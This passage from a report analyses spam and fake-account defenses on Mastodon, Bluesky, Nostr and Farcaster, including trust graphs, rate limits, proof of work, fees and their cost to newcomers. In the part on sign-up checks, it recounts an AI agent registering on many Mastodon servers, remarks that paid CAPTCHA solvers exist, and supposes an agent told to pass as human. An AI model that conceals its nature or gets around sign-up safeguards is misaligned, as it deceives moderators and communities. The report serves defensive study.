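A Fediseer guarantee concerns whether a server exists to send spam, and doesn't cover each person who signs up there. The Boom Protocol accounts that IFTAS documented were trying to join ordinary servers, and any that got in would have had the same standing as the server's real members. Post-X Society's trap server is a clearer case, because honest investigators ran it and it still filled up with fake accounts.

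Server-level trust also changes what an attacker has to do. X1 needs a follow from a real person on a graph of accounts, but on a graph of servers it only needs to get through sign-up on a server that others already trust. Sign-up is the step where AI agents have helped attackers most. The trust other servers place in that server then acts as an attack edge for every fake account that gets in. Refusing the server would stop these accounts but also shut out its real users.

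Blocking a whole server still makes sense when the attacker runs it, since one block removes every account on it. The AT Protocol offers less opportunity for this. Kleppmann and colleagues call the choice of PDS "fairly inconsequential" for users, and readers don't normally see which one an author uses. IFTAS's warning about Portal Kombat concerns servers that are not hostile but may be unmonitored, and blocking one could also remove real users.

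Combining the two levels would require a trust graph of accounts that works across servers. Babenhauserheide suggested how to adapt Freenet's method for this. If Ana follows Ben and has sent him *n* messages, her trust in him is

100 − 100/*n*

One message gives a trust of 0, two give 50, and ten give 90. Blocks count as negative ratings. Newcomers start visible on their home server, which replaces the puzzles. Under this rule, Ben's follow of X1 would carry no trust until he had written to it at least twice. A careless click would not be enough, but a fake account that drew Ben into conversation could still gain his trust.

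In a discussion on SocialHub, a forum for ActivityPub developers, Babenhauserheide also outlined a small trust server (*Scalable Moderation using a web-of-trust model*). Any fediverse server could submit ratings to it and get back a score for an account. The program was unfinished, and there is no sign that any large Mastodon server relies on one like it.

### Bluesky filters after collecting

Kleppmann and colleagues write that Bluesky, unlike Secure Scuttlebutt, is meant to let anybody talk to anybody, and they accept that this requires more moderation. The relay discards malformed data, illegal content and high-volume spam, and passes on the rest. Labelers' judgments take effect later, when an App View or PDS applies them. An App View also enforces blocks by dropping replies from anyone the original poster has blocked.

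Even a fake account that nobody sees can take up space on every service that copies the network. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, keeping a live copy of everyone's data on one server cost $153 a month, not counting the computing needed to turn that data into timelines. Floods of fake accounts raise that cost for anyone who wants to run an alternative to Bluesky's own services.

Follows are public on Bluesky, so a labeler could calculate trust scores from them. But a labeler publishes the same judgment to all its subscribers, which suits a global score better than a personal one. Feed generators can adapt to the reader. In *social graph filtering research*, a developer considers how to limit a feed to authors within a given number of steps of the viewer, and reports that the filter now works. The developer estimates that a user follows roughly 500 to 2,000 people, has 100,000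 to more than a million within two steps, and has millions within three. Bluesky had 41 million users by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Transparency Report Overview*. Secure Scuttlebutt's three-step rule would exclude far less on a network of that size, and a mistake by any one of a million people could let fakes through.

Bluesky has described some uses of the graph, such as letting users restrict replies to people they follow. Its *Progress Update* (2025) announced a system that maps "social neighborhoods", made up of people a user already interacts with or would probably like, and prioritizes replies from people nearby. The update includes no formula, so it is unclear how heavily the system weighs follows, or whether the thousand fakes could form their own neighborhood and attach it to Ana's. The update presents the system as a way to improve conversations, and the transparency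 overview attributes the detection of spam networks to separate automated systems.

Bluesky also reported that it considers follows when handling toxic replies. Replies from people the reader follows appear first, and toxic replies from anyone else take an extra click to see. Daily reports of antisocial behavior fell by about 79% after the change. That figure doesn't separate the effect of follows from the effect of the toxicity-detection software, and it measures complaints about behavior, not fake accounts.

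### How widely people use these systems

Few of these systems have published usage figures.

| System | Usage |
|---|---|
| Secure Scuttlebutt | At least 10,000 peers at the end of 2019 |
| Freenet's web of trust | About 13,000 identities and 250,000 trust links, in or before 2017 |
| Bluesky labelers | 62 in May 2024, of which 46 were working and 36 had issued labels |
| Pyramid, other trust-gated relays, Fediseer | No known count |

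The Scuttlebutt number is an estimate by the project's members, repeated in *Critiques protocolaires d'Internet* (2024). Babenhauserheide got the Freenet figures by crawling the network for *The Freenet social trust graph*. The figures include identities that others had marked as spammers, and one person can have several identities, so the number of people was smaller. Babenhauserheide (2017) published the data and later added a snapshot from November 2020, when the web of trust was under attack. Researchers could use that snapshot to test trust formulas against a real attack.

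The labeler counts come from *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024). Bluesky ran the most popular labeler, but independent labelers were issuing most of the labels within two months of being allowed to operate.

According to Pyramid's documentation, a tree can grow to thousands of members, but this is a design goal, not a count of actual members. Fediseer receives €0.47 a week from two patrons on the donation site Liberapay. This is little evidence of how many servers use Fediseer, but it suggests that those servers depend on someone's unpaid work.

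The small numbers weaken the evidence that these defenses work. Babenhauserheide concedes that spammers have much less money to make on Freenet than on the open web. A filter that works among 13,000 Freenet identities has not been tested against people with the motives of a scammer on mastodon.social.

### Do these designs bring back a central point?

Alex, a Nostr user, objects that a relay can apply a web of trust only by starting from some particular user's profile, "so it has to have an 'authority' anyway." Cheng and Friedman's theorem supports the need for a starting point, since a score without a seed is open to copying. In most of these systems, the authority is easy to identify. It is the owner on a relay running bitvora's program and the root member in Pyramid. Fediseer has a root server and, according to its documentation, one running copy, which relies on an outside directory of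 Lemmy servers.

The authority in wotrlay is less visible. By default, the relay gets its scores from one particular copy of Relatr, which scores authors from a single account's viewpoint. That account's follows could therefore determine the posting limits of thousands of authors who have never heard of its owner.

Defenders reply that users can leave. Kleppmann and colleagues call this "credible exit", meaning that if Bluesky loses its users' trust, other companies can offer the same service with the same data. dbzer0 expected that groups who disagreed about guarantees would start rival Fediseers, and that a server could join several (*Fediseer*). A Nostr user can change relays and keep the same key and followers.

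This is a good reply where alternatives are running. Balduf and colleagues found only one App View in 2024, operated by Bluesky, though others existed by 2025. Anyone can start a second Fediseer because the code is open, but they would have to persuade administrators to guarantee one another again.

The reply is weaker for the people a filter excludes. Farah can move to a relay that accepts her, but she can't make Ana read from it. Ana can switch, but she has no reason to because she doesn't know Farah wrote to her. Five's switch for showing hidden posts would help when the app does the filtering, but it can't reveal a post that the relay never stored.

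Alex's objection mostly doesn't apply to Secure Scuttlebutt and Freenet, since each user is their own seed and each device decides what to download. But a newcomer to Freenet still depends on existing users to set the puzzles and reply to the newcomer's first posts.

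## What do rate limits, proof of work and fees add?

Trust scores can't distinguish a real user from a fake account when nobody follows either of them. Rate limits, proof of work and fees place the same small burden on every unknown account, on the theory that it hardly matters to someone with one account but adds up for someone with a million.

### What does a rate limit count?

A rate limit caps how many actions someone may take in a given time, usually with a token bucket. Suppose a relay gives each account a full bucket of ten tokens and adds one every six minutes whenever there is room. Each post uses a token, and the relay refuses posts when the bucket is empty. Ana can answer ten people in a row, but then she has to wait six minutes between posts. She can post at most 250 times in her first day, using the ten tokens she started with and the 240 added later.

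The 1,001 fake accounts each have their own rate-limit bucket, so together they can post 250,250 times. Where keys are free, as on Nostr, a per-key cap limits each account but not the total number of posts one person can make by running many accounts.

Network addresses are harder to get than keys, but the spammers who attacked mastodon.social in 2023 had more than 1,500 of them. Bluesky's own servers cap sign-ups at 100 accounts per address every five minutes, which would allow 43 million accounts a day from 1,500 addresses. Even a cap of five a day would have allowed the spammers 7,500 accounts a day, and everyone sharing an address at a university or on a mobile network would have had to share those five sign-ups. IPv6, the newer address system, gives a typical home connection at least 2⁶⁴ addresses, so a server has to apply its cap to whole blocks of addresses.

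A cap can also shrink when an account behaves badly. *STARVESPAM* (Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for blockchains, where spammers flood the network with transactions. Each machine keeps its own score for every sender and lowers it when a transaction shows at least two of five warning signs, such as a burst of activity or a copy of the sender's earlier data. Senders with low scores get a lower cap. In a test on Ethereum data from a real spam wave, machines blocked over 95% of the spam and dropped 3% of legitimate traffic.

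That result depends on spammers keeping the same addresses, which Chotkan and colleagues consider realistic because spammers who change addresses can lose access to rewards. But a Nostr spammer loses nothing by discarding a key after the first warning, so how much unknown keys are allowed to do matters more than how known bad keys are penalized.

Trust scores can help set rate limits. The relay program wotrlay raises an author's allowance in steps as their score rises, but it still gives every new key one note a day, so an attacker can post more by creating more keys. A cap proportional to trust score would prevent this. Suppose a relay can handle a million posts a day and divides them in proportion to personalized PageRank from Ana's account. In the larger example graph, the fakes' joint share is 0.36%, so together they get about 3,600 posts a day. If the attacker created another million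 keys, all the fakes would still share those 3,600 posts.

Dev would get about 540 posts a day and Farah would get none, so the relay would have to reserve some posts for strangers. If it reserved 1,000 posts a day for all unknown accounts together, and a million fakes applied for them, Farah's chance of getting one would be about one in a thousand. This limit would protect the relay from overload but barely help Farah. The relay also needs a way to choose among strangers that doesn't favor whoever has the most keys.

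### Proof of work on Nostr

Proof of work makes senders spend computing time. Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that anyone sending an email first compute a moderately hard function of the message, and Back's Hashcash followed in 1997, as *Hashcashed Reputation with Application in Designing Watchtowers* (2020) recounts. Nostr's *NIP-13 Proof of Work* applies the idea to posts.

Every Nostr post has an ID, a 256-bit number that the app calculates by running the post through a hash function. Nobody can choose the function's output, so the only way to get an ID with a particular pattern is trial and error. NIP-13 measures proof of work by the number of zero bits at the start of the ID. The app adds an arbitrary number, called a nonce, to the post and keeps changing it until the ID has enough zeros. Each bit is zero half the time, so *d* leading zeros take about 2^*d* attempts on average. Anyone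 can check the result with a single hash.

The app also records its target number of zeros. Coracle's developer documentation explains that this separates someone who committed to 20 bits of work from someone who committed to 4 and got lucky. If a bulk sender made a million posts with a target of 4, about 15 would have at least 20 zeros by chance.

The estimates of computing time assume that a phone computes a million hashes a second and a graphics card ten billion. These are round figures, and real devices can be several times faster or slower. The 36-bit row uses the difficulty of the sample ID in the specification.

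| Leading zero bits | Average attempts | Phone | Graphics card | Posts per hour from one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second | 0.0001 seconds | 34 million |
| 29 | About 537 million | 9 minutes | 0.05 seconds | 67,000 |
| 36 | About 69 billion | 19 hours | 7 seconds | 520 |

The ratio between the two devices is Douceur's ρ, the attacker's advantage over the weakest honest machine. Here it is 10,000, and changing the difficulty of the work doesn't change it. Work that takes a phone one second per post is bearable for the user but barely slows the card. Work hard enough to limit the card to a few hundred posts an hour would take Ana's phone about a day per post. If the card rents for 50 cents an hour, work that takes her phone nine minutes costs the attacker less than a thousandth of a cent.

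Different puzzles can narrow the gap between graphics cards and ordinary processors. Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* describes Equi-X, a puzzle designed to do this and to give cryptocurrency miners no reason to build special chips for it. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, uses Equi-X against floods of connection requests. Such an attack needs an enormous number of requests, so a little computation for each one adds up, but spam needs far fewer messages. A thousand replies an hour would ruin Ana's notifications, and a single phone could do the 20-bit proof of work for all of them in 17 minutes, without a graphics card.

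It might be better to require more proof of work only from senders who look suspicious. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (2007) proposed making spam 1,000 times harder to send than wanted email. Each spamming computer could then send only around 24 messages a day, at an hour of work per message, while a wanted email would take under four seconds. The plan required a spam filter at least 99.9% accurate, and a filter that reads the text is unlikely to reach that accuracy against posts written by a language model.

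On Nostr, a trust score could replace the filter. People in Ana's follow graph would post without proof of work, while strangers would have to do nine minutes of it before their first reply to her. Farah might put up with that once, especially since she could have a faster machine do the work for her. But the attacker could use a faster machine too, and a graphics card could do the work for 67,000 fake accounts in the same hour. Spiegel noted that NIP-13 seemed to be little used as of 2024.

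### Do fees work better?

Fees avoid the main weakness of proof of work because faster hardware doesn't reduce what an attacker pays. Some Nostr relays charge for admission. Join Nostr, a website about the network, says some of them are good but warns that people who post only to paid relays lose every reader who doesn't use the same ones. The service filter.nostr.wine tries to restore some of this lost reach by collecting posts from public relays and filtering them by the user's social graph. Join Nostr also says 95% of relays can't cover their operating costs, which gives operators a reason to charge even where there is no spam.

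The best evidence about fees comes from Farcaster, a network that records its accounts on a blockchain and stores posts on independent servers. Everyone who joins has to rent a year's storage, partly to deter spam. *Behind Farcaster* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) reports that the price rose from $5 to $7 in October 2023, then fell in stages to $2 by August 2024. By May 2025 the network had collected about $2.5 million in storage fees.

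One of Farcaster's founders wrote, in a post that Ye and colleagues paraphrase, that charging for storage put off new users without doing enough to slow spam. The developers had discussed raising the price on a call in 2024. Notes from the call, in Pinata's *Farcaster Topics*, record the worry that a higher price would hinder good growth without deterring "airdrop farmers". An airdrop is a giveaway of cryptocurrency to a network's users, and farmers open many accounts to collect it many times. A farmer who expects $20 per account will readily pay $2 or $7 for storage.

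v, danromero and colleagues, in *FIP*, a 2025 proposal to change Farcaster's rules, reported that about half of new users of its main app left at the payment screen. Some of those may have been spammers, but it is hard to believe that most were. The proposal cut the fee to 20 cents, with a long-term target of about five. It rejected a free tier, on the grounds that an allowance too small for a real user would still be worth having for a spammer.

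At 20 cents each, the 1,001 fakes would cost about $200. The proposal also limited each unit of storage to 200 messages a day, so the fakes could send about 200,000 messages a day in total. Farcaster's experience suggests that there may be no price that newcomers can afford and that still deters spammers, at least while an account can earn its owner money. Some attackers will pay even when they don't expect a profit. Chotkan and colleagues mention a 2015 attack on Bitcoin in which someone spent over 200 bitcoins in fees to delay other people's transactions.

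### Which sign-up checks still stop AI agents?

Mastodon servers and personal data servers can check people before giving them an account, and so in effect charge a price in effort.

Email verification costs an attacker almost nothing if the server accepts throwaway addresses. Requiring an address from a large provider raises the cost somewhat. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found one shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37 each, though the buyer can use the same address on every server in the fediverse.

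Phone checks are often cheaper to defeat. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to receive a verification code by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID, but 26 cents in the US and 10 cents in the UK. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Farcaster's developers put the cost to an app of verifying a phone at about five cents, so a network could spend half as much on each check as an attacker pays for a UK code.

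CAPTCHAs have stopped at least one agent. In *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, Andy, an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, describes registering on a dozen Mastodon servers. At three of them, the registration went through and the confirmation email arrived, but the confirmation page had a CAPTCHA that Andy couldn't solve from its software. It noted that a person or a paid solving service could have solved it. Andy posted without trouble at toot.wales. Moderators at mastodon.social suspended it under a rule against generative AI accounts, citing a post in which it had explained that it kept memory files and had a human operator.

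This is only one case, and a different agent with control of a full browser might have passed all three CAPTCHAs. The suspension is more instructive because it resulted from people reading the agent's posts and depended on the agent being honest about its memory files. An agent told to pass as human would not have mentioned them.

With manual approval, a person reviews each application before letting the applicant in. This spared the "knock first" server, according to its proprietor, and held back many of the Boom Protocol accounts. But the Boom Protocol applications were easy to recognize, often from the username alone. Some applicants that an administrator took for a language model in July 2025 got in.

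Reviewing applications also takes more work than generating them. At 30 seconds each, a moderator needs more than eight hours to read a thousand applications, which a model can write for very little money. If the moderator approves one in fifty by mistake, the attacker gets 20 accounts.

Invite codes hold up better because an applicant needs a code from a member, not just a convincing paragraph. They work only while codes stay scarce and members are careful with them. If Ben gives a code to X1, the invitation acts as an attack edge, much like his follow. Invite codes are a trust graph applied at sign-up, and they have the same problem with Farah, who doesn't know anyone to ask for a code.

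### One account per human

Proof of personhood is stricter and would allow each person exactly one account, or one of each kind. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reviewed systems that try to do this without a government or company in charge. Such systems must prevent people from sharing an identifier or holding more than one, so the test has to be easy to pass once and hard to pass twice. Some systems ask people to be in a particular place at a particular time, which meets Douceur's condition that tests be simultaneous, since nobody can attend two meetings at once. Others rely on people vouching for one another, so they again depend on a trust graph.

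The systems also try to let people enroll without a central authority and without revealing who they are. Siddarth and colleagues describe a three-way tension between these two aims and keeping out duplicates. Tests that rely on humans outperforming AI have become much less secure since 2020.

Even a perfect system would limit only the number of accounts. A thousand people could each rent their account to the same operator, who could have an AI agent write all the posts. Siddarth and colleagues recognize the danger of people selling their membership, and most of the systems they reviewed pay members, or plan to, so that staying honest is worth more than selling.

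### A simple cost model

These measures are easier to compare as changes to what an attacker pays for attention. Let *C* be the total cost of a fake account in dollars, *T* the number of days it survives, and *V* the number of people who see its posts each day. Then

cost per view = *C* / (*T* × *V*)

Suppose an attacker's account costs 20 cents, lasts 20 days, and reaches 50 people a day, so the attacker gets 1,000 views for 20 cents. If moderators remove the account after two days, the price rises to $2 per thousand views. Raising the entry fee from 20 cents to $2 would cost the attacker the same, but Farah would have to pay it too. If the account lasts the full 20 days but a trust filter hides it from 99 of every 100 people who would have seen it, the price rises to $20 per thousand.

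| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Fees, phone and email checks, CAPTCHAs | Raise *C* |
| Proof of work | Raises *C* a little with every post |
| Manual approval, invite codes | Raise *C*, and limit how many accounts get in |
| Cap on sign-ups per address | Raises *C* slightly, since the attacker needs more addresses |
| Cap on posts | Lowers *V* |
| Moderation and denylists | Lower *T* |
| Trust score | Lowers *V*, and adds the cost of winning a real follower to *C* |
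| Proof of personhood | Limits the number of accounts, and raises *C* to the price of renting a person's account |

Because the terms multiply, three modest defenses together can be more effective than one strong one. Doubling the cost of an account, removing fakes twice as fast and halving their audience makes each fake account's view eight times as expensive. A higher *C* burdens every user, while a shorter *T* or a smaller *V* mainly burdens fake accounts, if moderation and trust scores are accurate.

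Accounts that only follow or like, such as those on Post-X Society's trap server, may never need readers, so for them *V* would have to count the follows or likes delivered.

The cost of writing the posts is part of *C*, and it has fallen sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

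If a post cost as much as one of those questions, an account that posted ten times a day for 20 days would have needed $60 of writing at the earlier price and 8 cents at the later one, which is less than half of a 20-cent entry fee. Spam doesn't require PhD-level science, so the true cost was probably lower at both dates, but writing, once a large part of an account's cost, is becoming a small one.

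Another 13-fold fall in AI prices would therefore help attackers only a little, cutting the cost of the account in this example from 28 cents to about 21, because fees don't fall with AI prices. Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly once that level is two years old, by about 4.7-fold a year. Better AI will probably now matter more for the other two terms, because an account that writes well may last longer before anyone reports it, and more people may choose to follow it.

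### Why does slow registration get through?

A volume limit depends on an attacker creating unusually many accounts, and IFTAS warned that Portal Kombat's handful a day doesn't stand out. Suppose a small server gets five real sign-ups a day and two from Portal Kombat. A cap of five sign-ups a day would turn away about the same share of real people as of fakes, and even a cap of two would only slow the operation down.

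Fees do no better. The 2,500 accounts that IFTAS had counted by April 2026 would have cost $500 at Farcaster's proposed price of 20 cents each and $5,000 at the old price of $2, neither of which is much for a state-backed operation. A graphics card could do 29 bits of proof of work for each of the 2,500 accounts in a little over two minutes in total. Approval and invite codes could stop slow registration, since they don't depend on speed, but someone has to run them, and Portal Kombat looks for servers with open sign-up and possibly nobody in charge.

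By then the accounts exist, and a trust graph has to limit who sees them. It is well suited to this because scores such as personalized PageRank don't depend on account age, so waiting six months helps the attacker only if they use the time to win real followers.

Volume limits are still useful when a few fakes get past the trust score. In the larger example graph, an app that hides everyone with a score below 0.01% leaves at most 36 fakes visible to Ana. With no cap, those 36 could send her as many replies as her relays would accept. A token bucket that allows each account 250 posts on the first day would limit them to 9,000 replies that day, and one that allows each stranger only 20 replies a day would limit them to 720. With the tighter cap but no trust score, a million fakes could send her 20 million replies a day.

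## Which real people do these defenses shut out?

Farah, who has no followers yet, scores zero from Ana's viewpoint, the same as a fake that no real person follows. A better formula wouldn't separate them, because the graph shows only whom Farah follows, and a fake can follow the same people. Hillebrand, who otherwise praises Nostr's web of trust, lists this "cold-start problem" among its unsolved problems. An established Nostr user who loses a secret key and starts again with a new one has the same problem.

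### Why newcomers pay when names are free

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999), Friedman and Resnick used game theory to argue that people have to distrust newcomers wherever users can easily change their names.

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but anyone can drop a name and come back under a new one.

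If names were permanent, members could keep each other honest by cooperating with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. This fails when names are free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and be treated well again. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after any cheating, but then one malicious member, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

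What does work is making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established members cheat them some of the time anyway. A cheat who takes a new name has to pay the dues again, which removes the profit from cheating. The cost to the community depends on α, the share of members who leave and are replaced each round:

share of the benefit lost = α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the members change each round, the loss is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes.

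They also give examples from real communities. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return. In a support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, a girl posed as a parent for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

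The proof shows that newcomers must be worse off than established members, but not that they must be invisible. In the model, dues also end automatically, usually after one round. Farah's dues end only when someone Ana's trust reaches decides to follow her, and that person may never see her posts.

In the model, each player also has only one name at a time, whereas an attacker flooding a network uses thousands at once. If the dues are only a waiting period, the attacker can wait with a thousand fake accounts as easily as with one. To deter a flood, the dues have to use up some of the attacker's resources for each account.

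### A single name for each person

Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees and found that a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat keeps out honest people with less money, a problem Farcaster later ran into. They proposed instead giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

An intermediary would issue these names without learning who holds which. Friedman and Resnick illustrate the method with a paper version. Farah types her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Farah can then show everyone a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. In software, this is called a blind signature,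 and Farah hides the name by multiplying it by a secret random number instead of sealing it in an envelope.

The intermediary could still guess which name is Farah's if it appeared minutes after her request, so she should wait a random amount of time before using it. People could also keep using ordinary names, but others would distrust them.

If nearly everyone accepted this system, newcomers would no longer need to pay dues, because a cheat who lost one name couldn't get another. But a moderator who wrongly banned Farah would shut her out of that community for good, since she couldn't get a second name either. Bans deter cheats more when a wider community shares one set of names, but wrongful bans also do more harm.

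The intermediary also needs a way to recognize each real person. Friedman and Resnick assumed that everyone would have an encryption key tied to their true identity, perhaps from a government or company. Mastodon, Nostr and the AT Protocol have no such authority, and people without accepted documents could not enroll with one. They admit that someone could collect several names by borrowing other people's identities, as is also possible with proof of personhood, but they expected most people to refuse to lend theirs.

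### How many real people does a filter cost?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a filter admits 80% of real newcomers and 1% of fakes, and that 1,000 real people sign up every week. In one week 50,000 fakes also try to join, and in another only 100 do.

| | Flood week | Quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Real people admitted | 800 | 800 |
| Fakes admitted | 500 | 1 |
| Share of admitted accounts that are fake | 38% | 0.1% |
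| Real people refused | 200 | 200 |
| Fakes refused | 49,500 | 99 |
| Share of refused accounts that are real | 0.4% | 67% |

The filter is well worth having in the flood week. More than a third of the accounts it admits are fake, but without it 98% would be. In the quiet week, it turns away 200 real people to stop 99 fakes, even though only 9% of newcomers would be fake without it.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an operator values the people turned away. The administrator who suspected that a language model had applied to a small Mastodon server in 2025 wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". For an operator who would accept ten fakes to keep one real person, this filter is worth using only when more than about 2,000 fakes arrive each week.

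The filter would have to be much stricter to get fakes below 10% of the accounts it admits. Without turning away more real people, it would have to admit fewer than 89 of the 50,000 fakes, or about one in 560.

Since the filter shuts out the same number of real people every week, it makes sense to use it only during attacks. The search service nostr.band offered a relay for this purpose, according to an announcement that verita84 (2024) reposted under the heading "How to make nostr worse". The relay carries posts from across Nostr but hides those by authors with a low trust rank, a score similar to PageRank. During a spam attack, users could set their apps to read only from this relay, then reconnect to the others when the attack ended. The announcement acknowledges that new accounts will be invisible until a trusted account interacts with them, so nobody will be able to greet them.

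The announcement doesn't give a false-positive rate, meaning the share of real people the relay hides. For newcomers with no trusted interactions, the rate is close to 100% by design. An overall rate could conceal this. If newcomers are 5% of the real people posting in a given week, a filter that admits 99% of established users and no newcomers still admits 94% of real people.

Checking a sample of the refused accounts can also mislead. In the example, the false-positive rate is 20% in both weeks, but an operator who inspected 250 refused accounts would expect to find one real person in the flood week and about 167 in the quiet week. SybilRank's results at Tuenti have the same limitation. They show that few of the lowest-ranked accounts were real, but not how many real people ranked low.

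To measure directly how often the filter hides real people, an operator would start with users known to be real, such as those who signed up at a meetup, and count how many it hid after a day, a week and a month.

### What happens to newcomers who are turned away

The best measurements come from Wikipedia, where editors can undo, or revert, each other's changes. After the site grew quickly between 2004 and 2007, its volunteers relied increasingly on software to find and remove bad edits. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examined how this affected well-meaning newcomers.

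Researchers drew a random sample of new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Reviewers who couldn't see the dates judged whether each newcomer's first edits were in good faith. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The proportion of newcomers acting in good faith had stayed about the same since 2006, so a wave of vandals doesn't explain the change.

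Good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying, after adjusting for how much they had edited and when they joined. The odds were much lower still if the reverting editor had used an automated tool, though the size of that extra effect is very uncertain.

However, reverts can't account for the whole decline. By 2007, another 12% of good-faith newcomers were having edits reverted. Even if all of them had left as a result, the share who stayed would have fallen by only about three percentage points, but it fell by fourteen. Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that other changes over those years also reduced it, including deleted articles and rules that had become harder for newcomers to influence.

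Newcomers also had trouble finding out why their edits were reverted. When a new editor objected on an article's discussion page, editors who had reverted the change by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Huggle, a tool for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time. Bots never replied, but 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with one.

Wikipedia's tools screen what people write, so they most closely resemble approval queues and spam filters. A trust score may discourage newcomers even more. A Wikipedia newcomer can at least see that someone removed the edit, but if Ana's app hides Farah's reply, Farah sees only that nobody answered.

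Many newcomers leave Mastodon even though it has no trust score. According to *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023), 69% of people who had moved from Twitter were still active after one month, 55% after three and 45% after six. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) followed 1,500 newcomers and found that about 500 remained regularly active.

The server newcomers join seems to affect whether they stay. Colglazier analyzed millions of new accounts in *Do Servers Matter on Mastodon?* and found that those on the largest general servers were less likely to remain active. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) reports that most academics who moved from Twitter stopped posting regularly, but those on servers devoted to their field were more likely to stay. People who choose a specialist server may be more committed to begin with, but the pattern fits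 the idea that newcomers stay where someone is likely to answer them.

Nostr's numbers look worse. shawn (2025), who argues for better app design, wrote that the share of users still active after 30 days was heading toward zero, with about 10,000 people active each day. shawn blames the apps, where posts and followers disappear when people switch apps. Some abandoned keys must belong to spammers or to people who now use a different key, so these figures overstate how many people left. They also don't separate the effect of trust filters from that of bad software. An app could measure the filters' effect by exempting a random half of newcomers from them and comparing how many in each half stayed.

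### What helps a newcomer get in?

#### Follow packs

In June 2024, Bluesky introduced starter packs, which are lists of up to 150 accounts that a newcomer can follow with one click. Anyone can make one. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) found that about a fifth of all follows on Bluesky had come from starter packs by the end of that year, and that people had kept 94% of those follows.

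People listed in a pack gained up to 85% more new followers than similar people who weren't. But only about 6% of users appeared in any pack, and Balduf and colleagues found signs that packs made popular accounts more popular. Packs also mostly strengthened existing communities instead of connecting new ones.

Farah's score depends on who follows her, and using a pack only adds accounts that she follows. If she follows 150 accounts and none of them follows her back, her score from Ana's viewpoint is still zero. The pack does help her own app, which can use those 150 people to decide which strangers to show her. But if every newcomer followed the same default pack, whoever chose its accounts would also decide where trust starts for all of them.

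A pack could instead list newcomers, so established users could welcome a group of them with one click. The pack's editor would then be vouching for everyone on it. Balduf and colleagues found signs of a market in which people paid to be listed in packs, so readers would need a reason to trust the editor.

Newcomers could also bring their contacts from another network. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) describes an earlier study of Pinterest and Last.fm in which copying people's Facebook connections helped them settle in, although active users later formed new ones. Copied connections would raise Farah's score only if her friends were already on the new network and followed her account.

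#### Vouching

The most direct remedy is for someone Ana trusts to follow Farah. When someone invites a friend, an app could ask the inviter to follow the friend immediately, and suggest that the friend first write to people they already know.

A newcomer's visibility depends heavily on who vouches for them. In the larger example graph, a follow from Chloe would lift Farah's personalized PageRank above the 0.01% cutoff, but a follow from Dev, who is one step further away, would not. Newcomers who know only people at the edge of a network will remain hidden from most of it.

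A Nostr user posting as "Repeatedly nuked profile" argues that the existing community scares newcomers away, so apps should suggest no accounts and instead help newcomers bring in their own friends and relatives. That might make Nostr more pleasant to join, but trust scores can't distinguish ten relatives who follow only one another from ten fake accounts that do the same, and all of them score zero. If an established user followed any one of the relatives, some trust would reach the others.

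Prost, a proposed system that nobody has built yet, would make vouching riskier because members would stake some of their own reputation on the newcomers they vouch for. Ben might then look more carefully at X1, but he would also have less reason to take a chance on Farah. Honest strangers with no close friends on the network would be the most likely to lose out.

Freenet lets newcomers in without anyone vouching for them if they solve puzzles, which works only while software can't solve them. nostr.band has also tried to give newcomers a start without vouching. Hillebrand reports that it gives initial trust to accounts with a verified name at a web domain. nostr.band's documentation says spammers who get this trust will probably lose it during the calculation, because almost nobody interacts with spam. Farah would probably lose hers too, because almost nobody interacts with her yet.

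#### A separate view for strangers

Ana's app could put replies from unknown accounts in a separate folder. Ana could then find Farah's reply there, but during a flood it would be among thousands of fake ones.

Readers could share the work of looking through the unknown accounts. Suppose the app shows Ana 20 of them a day, chosen at random from Farah and the 1,001 fakes. Farah has about a 2% chance of appearing each day. If 100 volunteers each looked at their own random 20, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them would see her. With a million fakes, that chance would fall to 0.2%. A separate folder therefore works well in ordinary weeks but poorly during a large flood, when a reader might reasonably turn it off.

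#### Time-limited admission

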